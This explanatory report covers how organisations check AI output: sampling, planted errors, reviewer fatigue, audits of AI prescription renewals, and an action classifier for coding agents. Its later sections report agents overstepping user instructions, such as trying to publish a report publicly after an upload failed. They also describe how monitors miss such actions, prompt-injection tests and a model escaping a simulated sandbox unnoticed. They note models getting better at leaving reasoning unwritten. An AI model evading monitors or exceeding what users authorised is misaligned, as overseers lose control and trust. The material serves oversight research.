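Factories have long used acceptance sampling to inspect goods. An inspector checks a sample from each batch, accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects, and otherwise rejects it. Switching rules make inspection stricter or looser according to recent results. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, inspectors move from normal to tightened inspection once two batches have failed within any five in a row. They return to normal after five batches in a row have passed. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, they stop accepting goods until the supplier has fixed the cause.

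The organisation could treat each day's output as a batch. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 600 outputs a day and catch 70% of the faults in it, and a day fails if they find eight or more. At a normal fault rate of 1%, about 6% of days will fail by chance. If the fault rate doubles, about 60% will. If inspection is tightened after two failures in a five-day week, this would happen in about 4% of weeks at the normal fault rate and about 91% at the doubled rate.

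For AI output, tightening inspection could mean failing a day's work at six faults instead of eight, reading a larger sample, or holding a batch back until its sample passes. A larger sample needs more reviewers or slower agents. The method can also miss a rise in faults, because the level of inspection depends on how many faults reviewers find. If the agents' fault rate doubles just as tired reviewers begin to miss half of what they used to catch, reviewers find as many faults as before and inspection stays at the normal level.

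A faulty AI output can also reveal more than a faulty screw. If a reviewer finds an invoice with last year's discount, the organisation can search all 10,000 outputs for the same discount and correct every invoice that has it. Most of a sample's value may come from finding further faults in this way, as long as someone traces each sampled fault to its cause.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a similar escalation for AI companies, but its audits would test people. Auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. A failure would pause any release that depends on the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything and force it to roll back affected releases.

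Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. If staff would fail 25% of the audits, 17 are enough for a 99% chance. If they would fail 5%, it takes 90, or 45 for a 90% chance. A company can't hold many 90-minute oral examinations in a quarter, so under the proposal, when failures are rare, auditors would choose most cases by warning signs and the rest at random to follow trends. The proposal is untested, but it addresses a weakness of auditing outputs alone, which is that a sample of sound code doesn't show whether anyone could repair the code if it broke.

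### Using two reviewers to estimate what both missed

Two people who check the same outputs separately can estimate how many faults they both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by tagging some fish and seeing how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught six of the first one's 20, which suggests a detection rate of 30%. If 15 faults are 30% of the total, then the total is 50. In general,

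estimated total = faults found by A × faults found by B/faults found by both = 20 × 15/6 = 50

Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different faults, so about 21 remain. The first reviewer found 6 of the 15 faults that the second reviewer found, which gives the first a detection rate of 40% without anyone needing to know the right answers beforehand.

Six shared faults are too few for a precise estimate, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 80. A better estimate would require much more reading. At a 1% fault rate, it takes a sample of 5,000 outputs to include about 50 faults, and reading them all twice would occupy the organisation's whole team for nearly 17 days.

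The method also assumes that a fault the first reviewer catches is no easier for the second to catch than any other fault. This is rarely quite true. Suppose another 50 faults contradict a contract that neither reviewer opens. The two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 100, with 71 unfound. Reviewers who share training, compare notes or follow the same checklist tend to find too many of the same faults, which makes the estimate too low. If one reviewer looks for wrong figures and the other for bad wording, they will find too few of the same faults, and the estimate will be too high.

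The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning that faults remain. Two careful reviewers who find few of the same faults have probably missed many others, but near-perfect agreement may mean only that both miss the same kinds of fault. The same caution applies when the second reviewer is an AI system. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge can make the same errors as the system it evaluates.

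### When a later check is enough

A random check before release protects only the outputs the reviewer reads, unless the organisation holds back the whole batch. Checking the same sample a day later removes that protection for the 600 sampled outputs, but it gives almost the same information about the other 9,400. The information is sometimes better, because by then a customer may have complained or a bank may have returned a payment.

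Later checks work well for faults that repeat and can be undone. Suppose a wrong discount starts to affect one output in 200, or 50 a day. The daily sample will contain about three of them, and reviewers who catch 70% of the faults they read have an 88% chance of noticing at least one on the first day. The organisation can then send about 50 corrected invoices. Later checks work less well for a single wrong payment, because probably nobody will read it, and if someone does, the recipient may already have spent the money.

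The benefit of checking an output before release, compared with checking it afterwards, is roughly

chance of a fault × detection rate × loss that nobody can undo later

Suppose a faulty invoice costs €300 if nobody corrects it, and correcting it later recovers €280. With a 1% fault rate and a 70% detection rate, checking beforehand saves only €0.14 more per invoice than checking afterwards, so even a small cost of delay outweighs it. For a €100,000 payment that the bank can't recall, checking beforehand saves €70 more per payment, even if only one such payment in a thousand is wrong.

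Reid and colleagues recommend a similar division. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar, that reach outside the organisation, or in which the system has little confidence. It can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. The organisation can correct a letter that quotes the wrong price, but it can't undo a decision the customer made after reading it. The safest rule is to count an action as reversible only if staff have reversed that kind of action before, within the time a later check would take.

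### Audit schemes in use

Utah has published unusually specific rules for auditing an AI system's decisions. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of review by doctors. The department describes a similar arrangement for Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medicines.

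| Stage | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors check every case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement required |
| Doctors check every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement required |
| Doctors check a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

The pass marks allow for more disagreement than they appear to. Legion passes the first stage with up to four disagreements in 250 cases, which could happen by luck even if the true rate of disagreement were 3.6%. It would pass the second stage with nine disagreements, so a true rate of up to about 1.6% would still be plausible. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because a doctor reviewing the AI's decision may simply go along with it.

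Doctronic's draft protocol names doctors' agreement as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. It moves from one stage to the next according to the number of patients, and unlike the switching rules in factories, it has no step that restores full review after bad results. The state can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time, but that is a much blunter response.

The first stage mattered because doctors disagreed with about one in 11 of the AI's early renewal recommendations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The company has since claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic's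 *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

When members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That was still true in July, when the company expected to fully automate refills soon (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). By the end of September, the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. According to Nonalgorithmic, the first 250 checks apply to each group of medicines, but the draft counts 250 patients in all. The draft lists at least nine classes of drugs, so if those are the groups, full review before release could cover more than 2,000 requests.

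Researchers also audit AI output before they rely on it. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used an automated pipeline to label 19,405 research papers, and a person then checked a sample of 1,000, or about 5%. The sample matched the mix of sources in the full collection, and the reviewer couldn't just go along with the AI's labels or reasons because they were hidden. After the audit, the researchers corrected the study's main count by multiplying the automated total by about 0.42.

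The strength of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of checks, so similar percentages, such as the 5% in that study and the 5–10% in Utah, can provide very different evidence. Doctronic received about 257 requests a month in its first nine months, so a 5% sample would be about 13 cases a month and a 10% sample about 26. Even if doctors never missed a fault and found none, 26 checks could not rule out a fault rate of 10%, and 13 could not rule out 20%. For the organisation with 10,000 outputs a day, a 5% sample would be 500 checks every day.

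## Keeping reviewers attentive and measuring whether they are

The conclusions an organisation can draw from a random sample depend on the share of faults its reviewers catch, and the sample itself can't measure that share. The organisation therefore needs to measure its reviewers' attention as well as maintain it. Mitchell and colleagues list six groups of remedies: making reviewers pause and think, choosing which actions need approval, monitoring the reviewers, training them, scheduling their work, and designing their role. They argue for these remedies but didn't test them, and much of the best evidence comes from airports.

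### False bombs in real luggage

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect something. Hofer and Schwaninger describe the feedback in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005). Screeners see one message after catching an added image, another after missing one, and a third after raising an alarm on a bag without one. After catching an added image, the screener examines the bag again with that image removed. After an alarm on a bag without an added image, staff inspect the bag itself.

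Airports typically add false threats to 1–4% of bags. If the organisation planted errors in 3% of the 600 outputs its reviewers read each day, 18 would contain a planted error and about six a real one, so the apparent fault rate would rise from 1% to 4%. This should counteract the prevalence effect. For the model reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best criterion would fall from 2.30 to 1.59, and the detection rate would rise from 10% to 28%. The team would catch about 1.6 real faults a day instead of 0.6, but would also raise about three false alarms a day instead of fewer than one. Real people adjust less than this ideal observer, so the gain would probably be smaller.

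Planted errors also provide the missing detection rate. Reviewers would see 90 planted errors in a five-day week. If they catch 63, their detection rate is about 70%, give or take ten percentage points. If they also find 20 real faults among the other 2,910 outputs, the true number is about 20/0.7, or 29, which gives a fault rate of 1%. Counting only the faults they found would have given 0.7%.

Scoring individual reviewers takes longer. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million false threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. With about 100 false threats per screener, reliability reached 0.7, enough for a first impression. Experts recommend at least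 0.8 for scores that affect someone's job, which took 159 to 324 false threats per screener.

A standard formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × old reliability/(1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Each of the organisation's five reviewers would meet about 18 planted errors a week. If the reviewers differ as much as the screeners did, the reliability of a week's scores would be about 0.3, so about 70% of the variation between those scores would be due to chance. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer each week would mostly be punishing people for bad luck. Each reviewer would need 28 working days to meet 100 planted errors.

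### Do the scores predict anything real?

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the 1,184 tests that Buser and colleagues analysed. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at spotting false threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, which would take an average screener from 79% to about 85%.

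This is good evidence that the scores measure something useful, though an earlier study had found such a link in only one of two data sets. The scores also overstated how well screeners detected real items, because screeners found false threats more often. Because everyone at the airport worked with false threats, the study can't show how much the false threats improved detection.

One reason the scores are too high is that some false threats look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had professional screeners rate images from an airport's system. The screeners judged that 34% had visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for these artefacts instead of weapons. Similarly, an invoice reviewer could learn to look for suspiciously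 round numbers instead of errors if every planted error involved one.

Familiarity with the images causes a similar problem. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, each type of machine drew on a library of about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. Scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved and perhaps because they had seen the images before. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell good ones from very good ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate nears 90%.

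Feedback on planted errors can mislead reviewers. A screener who raises an alarm and is told that no threat was planted may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. An office reviewer who sees "no planted error here" could make the same mistake, so the organisation should give feedback only after the reviewer has finished with the output.

### Planting errors in AI output

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a similar test for companies whose agents do AI research. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout its agents' work and report how many got past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but they know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment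 with dangerous commands comes close to such a test, but its participants were hired testers approving an agent's requests.

The idea has precedents outside airports. American clinical laboratories must test samples whose known results are withheld from them, along with real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

An organisation can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in the outputs they actually read. If it instead planted 100 errors at random across all 10,000 outputs, about six would reach a reviewer, and at a detection rate of 70% the reviewers would catch about four. That 4% catch rate describes the whole check, but it doesn't show whether reviewers are careless or have too much to read.

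*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a related test in which an AI system tries to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors, and the company records the percentage of attempts that its oversight detects. The paper rates the test's feasibility as low to moderate because the company would need an isolated copy of its working environment.

Good planted errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into research papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy to spot that the benchmark was useless. Making harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. The same method would suit AI-written letters, where a missing warning may do more harm than a misspelt name.

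The organisation must also keep planted errors from reaching customers, so software should withdraw the altered output even if the reviewer approves it. Reading 18 planted errors a day takes 54 minutes of the team's 30 hours, and someone has to write them. The test should also include some outputs known to be sound, to measure false alarms.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers detect errors in everyday work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. This is a serious weakness in a one-off audit, but a permanent scheme partly relies on the effect, since reviewers who always expect a planted error have a reason to keep looking.

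### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to a suggestion once they have seen it. A cognitive forcing step makes them think before they can accept one. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such steps with 199 people, who were asked to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient. A simulated AI gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

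Overall, these participants followed wrong advice significantly less than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, though the steps helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than they helped others. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Many programmers already switch off ordinary approval prompts, and a more annoying prompt gives them another reason to do so.

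A reviewer could apply the first of these steps to invoices by working out the total from the contract before seeing the agent's figure. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this also leaves a record of the reviewer's independent view. They also suggest questions for high-stakes decisions, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.

Forcing steps take time that reviewers could spend on other outputs. If one adds a minute to a three-minute check, the five reviewers can read 450 outputs a day instead of 600. They would need a detection rate of 93% to catch as many faults as they do now at 70%. If their detection rate had fallen to 30%, raising it to 40% would be enough. Forcing steps therefore make most sense where reviewers miss many faults, or where somebody has to check every output anyway, as with large payments.

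Marking doubtful passages is less demanding. In a 2025 study of people using a language model to research products, Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues found that colour-coding the model's answers by confidence helped users notice wrong information. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, also in 2025, found that the benefit depends on which passages are marked. In their experiment, 30 programmers completed AI-written code. Highlighting the parts a programmer would most likely need to change made them faster and their edits better targeted, but highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability did not help.

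More informative approval prompts, such as those Hossain and colleagues tested, help with the whole decision, whereas marking passages can draw reviewers' attention away from the unmarked ones. Suppose 60% of faults lie in marked passages. If marking raises reviewers' detection rate from 70% to 90% in those passages but lowers it from 70% to 40% elsewhere, their overall rate is still 70%.

### Why fewer requests can mean more safety

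A company worried about its agents may be tempted to send every action to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this can backfire. An automatic guard scores each of 125 agent actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many requests have already arrived:

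reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − capacity))

The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A guard that sends too few actions for review lets dangerous ones through itself, while one that sends too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions.

| Requests before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
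|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An extra request uses up attention that the reviewer will need for later ones. Suppose the reviewer's reliability is falling and ten dangerous actions are still to come. If one more request now lowers the chance of stopping each of them by 0.02, the reviewer will catch 0.2 fewer on average. Sending the request therefore makes sense only if the chance that it is a dangerous action and the reviewer will stop it is above 20%, and for a routine test command that chance is far lower.

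Turan openly assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and simulated the reviewer, so the result shows what would happen if people tired this way. The percentages are not useful as targets because about two-thirds of the 125 actions were risky, far more than in ordinary work, and the simulated reviewer never recovered by taking a break. The guard was also poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, which is why so many dangerous ones got through even at the best setting.

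Removing harmless requests gives reviewers more time to read the others, but Yan's experiment with rules written in advance suggested that they won't necessarily read more carefully.

Someone also has to decide which requests are harmless. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic one called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real reviewers may agree more or less than the simulated ones, but a company can't assume that its staff agree on which actions are risky.

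Batch review also lets the agent ask for approval less often, because the reviewer sees all its changes together after it finishes a logical unit of work. This could reveal problems that no single request shows, as in the earlier example of the file sent to an auditor. It may also encourage more thought, since users reject plans far more often than single actions. But batch review works only for actions that can wait or be undone, and Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial of whether it helps reviewers catch more faults.

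### Breaks and rotation

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, followed by a ten-minute break or a different task. The limit probably comes from older research on watching for simple signals, not from studies of luggage screening. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a laboratory experiment from 2020, screeners who worked for an hour without a break were as good at detecting threats as those who rested every 20 minutes, though the breaks reduced distress.

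Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, ran a four-month study at a working airport, randomly assigning screeners to the normal time limit or to sessions of up to an hour. In the longer sessions, the detection rate held steady when bags arrived at a low or average pace. When bags came fast, screeners sped up as the session went on and missed more false threats. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider allowing 30 or 40 minutes. Screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study supports flexible breaks better than it supports a compulsory hour.

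An earlier airport study they describe found the same pattern. When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. That pace allows about 11 seconds per image, the same time the organisation's reviewers would have per output if they tried to look at all 10,000. Slowing the flow of work may improve detection more than adding breaks to a rushed day.

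Rotation can mean moving people between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. An experiment supports the second kind. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people supervise an automatic engine monitor in a flight simulator. Participants who took over the monitoring by hand for ten minutes caught significantly more of the automation's failures afterwards than people whose monitor stayed automatic throughout. For an invoice reviewer, this would mean preparing some invoices by hand mid-shift, which could also help preserve the skill.

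In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends rotating AI review among teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for verification errors, and occasionally bringing in outside experts. Outsiders haven't had months to get used to the system's output, but they don't know the customers, so they may be slower and miss faults a regular reviewer would recognise. These suggestions are reasonable, but nobody appears to have tested them in AI review.

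### Reviewers who gain by approving

Even a well-rested reviewer may have an incentive to approve output without checking it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who checks an output should not benefit from its approval. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on sending contracts quickly is a poor choice to review them. Organisations should also drop targets that reward volume, such as those in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

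Elaine Duffus of the compliance company Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that people with incentives to work fast will probably defer to the AI. In the company's survey of 230 American bank professionals, 27% chose misaligned incentives as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, second to automation bias at 34%. Both sources give opinions about the problem, and neither shows that separating the roles solves it.

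Keeping the reviewer separate from the person who wants the task finished is difficult for the most common users of agents. A programmer who approves an agent's commands is both, and asking a colleague to review each command would be impractical. A second reviewer is more realistic for a few consequential actions, such as deleting a customer database. That colleague needs time set aside to review and must be free to refuse without answering to the programmer's manager for the delay.

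### Signs that a reviewer has stopped looking

Organisations already have data that might show reviewers' attention fading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. Fewer refusals may be another sign. Fewer questions may also be a sign, especially when the stakes rise, because a careful reviewer would normally want more information before approving a large payment than a small one.

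Each sign has an innocent explanation. Reviews get shorter as people learn the work, refusals fall as the agents improve, and questions become unnecessary when the agents supply better evidence. A combination is stronger evidence. For example, if reviewers spend 40 seconds on both a ten-line change and a 500-line change, experience is unlikely to explain the short reviews.

Coney suggests asking reviewers how confident they are in an output before and after they check it. High confidence with low accuracy would point to complacency. But the organisation can calculate accuracy only where it knows the right answer, so the method works best alongside planted errors or a second audit.

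Delays can show that a review team is overloaded, even if each reviewer works carefully. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding up the time from an agent's action to an alert, from the alert to a human review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company that counted only the time until someone opened the alert would miss that last delay and rate the response as excellent.

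Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may later use the data to judge performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on false threats. An organisation could limit the harm by keeping individual records away from line managers and deleting them after a fixed period. Coney recommends showing the team anonymous results, which would let people learn from missed errors without singling anyone out.

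Reviewers can also game the measures. If managers demand three minutes per output, a reviewer can leave the file open without reading it. If they count questions, the reviewer can ask one about every invoice. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to improve it. Planted errors are harder to game if they are realistic and the test also counts false alarms, because the easiest way to score well is then to find the errors. Checking times and question counts are therefore most useful for deciding where to plant more errors. If a reviewer's checking time suddenly halves, the manager will learn more by planting a dozen extra errors than by giving a warning.

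### Which measures have the best evidence

The table ranks measures by the strength of the evidence that they help reviewers catch faults or show how many faults reviewers miss, with the strongest first. None of this evidence comes from long-term trials with professional auditors of AI output.

| Measure | Best evidence | If the reviewer's judgement has declined |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Four years of airport data, with scores that predicted covert tests | Reveal the decline but don't repair it |
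| Forcing steps and better information | Several experiments, mostly short | Become less useful, because a tired reviewer can go through the motions |
| Returning to manual work for a while | A flight-simulator experiment | Can restore attention, but restoring lost skill takes longer |
| Fewer or slower requests | Airport data on pace, and Turan's simulation | Help if overload caused the decline |
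| Breaks | Laboratory and airport studies, which found less distress but little change in detection at a normal pace | Still work if someone else enforces them |
| Batch review | Arguments, and users' greater readiness to reject plans | Still needs a careful reader |
| Separating reviewers from those who gain | Arguments and past failures | Still removes the incentive to approve |
| Warning signs in review data | Arguments, with innocent explanations for every sign | Can prompt a closer look |

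Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation, role separation, planted errors and later audits stay effective as a reviewer's judgement declines, because they don't depend on what the reviewer thinks at the time. This is mostly right, and a good reason not to rely on forcing steps alone. But a break won't help a reviewer who no longer knows what a correct invoice looks like, and rotation helps only if the next person knows the work.

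Planted errors help only if the organisation acts on the results. Suppose the five reviewers catch 36 of a week's 90 planted errors instead of the usual 63. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the manager can arrange rest, retraining or a lighter load. But if the reviewers missed real faults at the same rate, they also let through about 17 of them that week instead of the usual nine. Another team of five would need nearly five days to reread the week's work, so they should start with the outputs whose faults would do the most damage.

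## Machine checkers, slower output and limits on use

Even attentive, well-tested reviewers can read only 600 of the organisation's 10,000 daily outputs. The organisation could have another AI system check everything, slow its agents until people can keep up, or keep agents away from work that nobody can check properly.

### How a machine checker decides

A machine checker examines another system's output or actions and passes, flags or blocks them. An unusually well-documented example is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether to allow actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic describes it as a language model that runs after a simpler set of rules. Those rules let the agent read files and edit the ones in its own project, because such edits are easy to review later. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the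 classifier.

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. An action that passes goes ahead at once. If the quick answer is to block, the model examines the same material again and reasons it through before deciding. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions:

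| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step lets more of the dangerous actions through, but without it the classifier would often interrupt harmless work. With 7,200 agent requests a day, as in the earlier example, the quick answer alone would block about 610 harmless requests, while the full procedure would block about 29.

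The classifier assesses what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and the files and pages because they may contain an attacker's instructions. But without this context, when the agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier can't always determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

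After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if nobody is there to ask.

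People who see a request only after the classifier blocks an action should find it easier to stay alert. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 83% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the rest, about one in six blocked actions is dangerous. The prevalence effect should therefore be much weaker for these people than for someone answering ordinary prompts.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) has not agreed to let the project's history be overwritten. The person who gave the instruction is clearly better placed to judge such cases.

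The 17% is also rough, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or the problem had come to light later, so they can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who carefully reviews every action may be worse off with the classifier, but argues that it doesn't need to be flawless to help people who would otherwise skip the prompts.

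### Results from real sessions

In the earlier comparison of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, severe unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. Anthropic had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as severe if it scored at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database.

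These users risked damage to real projects, unlike the hired testers in Anthropic's experiment. But they chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Auto mode lets agents work for longer stretches, so each session has more chances to be flagged. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often (6.3/2.4), auto mode would have caused more serious harm per session overall, despite its lower percentage.

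The grading may also miss some harms. If the grading model and the classifier both fail to recognise a kind of harm, the comparison will make the classifier look better than it is.

### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic's figures for the 1,053 hired testers, and for the classifier on the same dangerous commands, are enough to work out how far their catches overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
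|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped six more, raising the total to 89.6%. In general,

combined detection rate = M + (1 − M) × h

where M is the machine's detection rate and h is the share of its misses that the person catches. A person's overall detection rate can be a poor guide to h. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Presumably some commands looked less dangerous to both.

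The testers refused few commands of any kind, and this was a bigger problem than the blind spots they shared with the classifier. Even if they had caught the classifier's misses as often as they caught other commands, the combined rate would have been only 90.6%. A reviewer who caught 60% of the classifier's misses would raise it to 95.6%.

The same data can test the method of estimating missed faults from two reviewers' lists. Using only what the testers and the classifier each caught, the method gives an estimate of 937 × 143/137, or about 978 dangerous commands in total, which implies that neither caught 35 of them. The actual number that neither caught was 110.

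Two machine checkers could have even more in common, especially if they use the same underlying model. If each misses 11% of faults and their misses are unrelated, about 1.2% of faults will get past both. If the second misses half of the faults the first misses, 5.5% will. An organisation therefore can't work out the combined miss rate by multiplying the rates its suppliers quote.

### Testing the checker

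People may come to trust a checker that raises no alarms for the same reason they trust an agent with a clean record. But a lack of alarms could mean either that nothing is wrong or that the checker isn't working. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological risks.

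Machine checkers are at least easier to test than people. An organisation can run thousands of planted errors through one overnight, without the fatigue or resentment that such a test could cause in human reviewers. Developers can also ask outsiders to test a checker with attacks the developers haven't seen. Apollo Research did this for Anthropic's classifier and shared some successful attacks, which Anthropic used to improve it. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

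Good scores can still be misleading. Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic hired, put malicious instructions in web pages and other material to try to hijack Claude models running in auto mode. None of its 720 attempts succeeded. But it used only 72 scenarios, ten times each, so by the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate in new scenarios would be nearer 4% than 0.4%. Even with auto mode switched off, the newest models resisted more than 99.9% of attacks, so the result is very weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

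The organisation could use its reviewers to measure how many faults its checker misses. If the machine catches 80 of the day's 100 faults, about 0.2% of the outputs it passes are faulty. A random daily sample of 600 passed outputs would contain about one fault, so reading them would do little to protect customers directly. Over 20 working days, though, reviewers who catch 70% of the faults they read would find about 17, enough to notice if the number the machine misses doubles.

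### Agents that are becoming harder to monitor

Machine checkers also depend on what the monitored system reveals. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests models before their release. Its summary *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

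One reason is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out the steps. Among models tested earlier, the best could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

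AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The test shows what a model can do when told to, not how often it would try in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

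Claude Code's classifier does not use the agent's reasoning, so it is unaffected when agents write less of it down. Anthropic argues that monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning complement each other, because a harmful plan may show up only in the actions or only in the reasoning. If written reasoning becomes less informative, oversight will depend more on monitors that check only actions.

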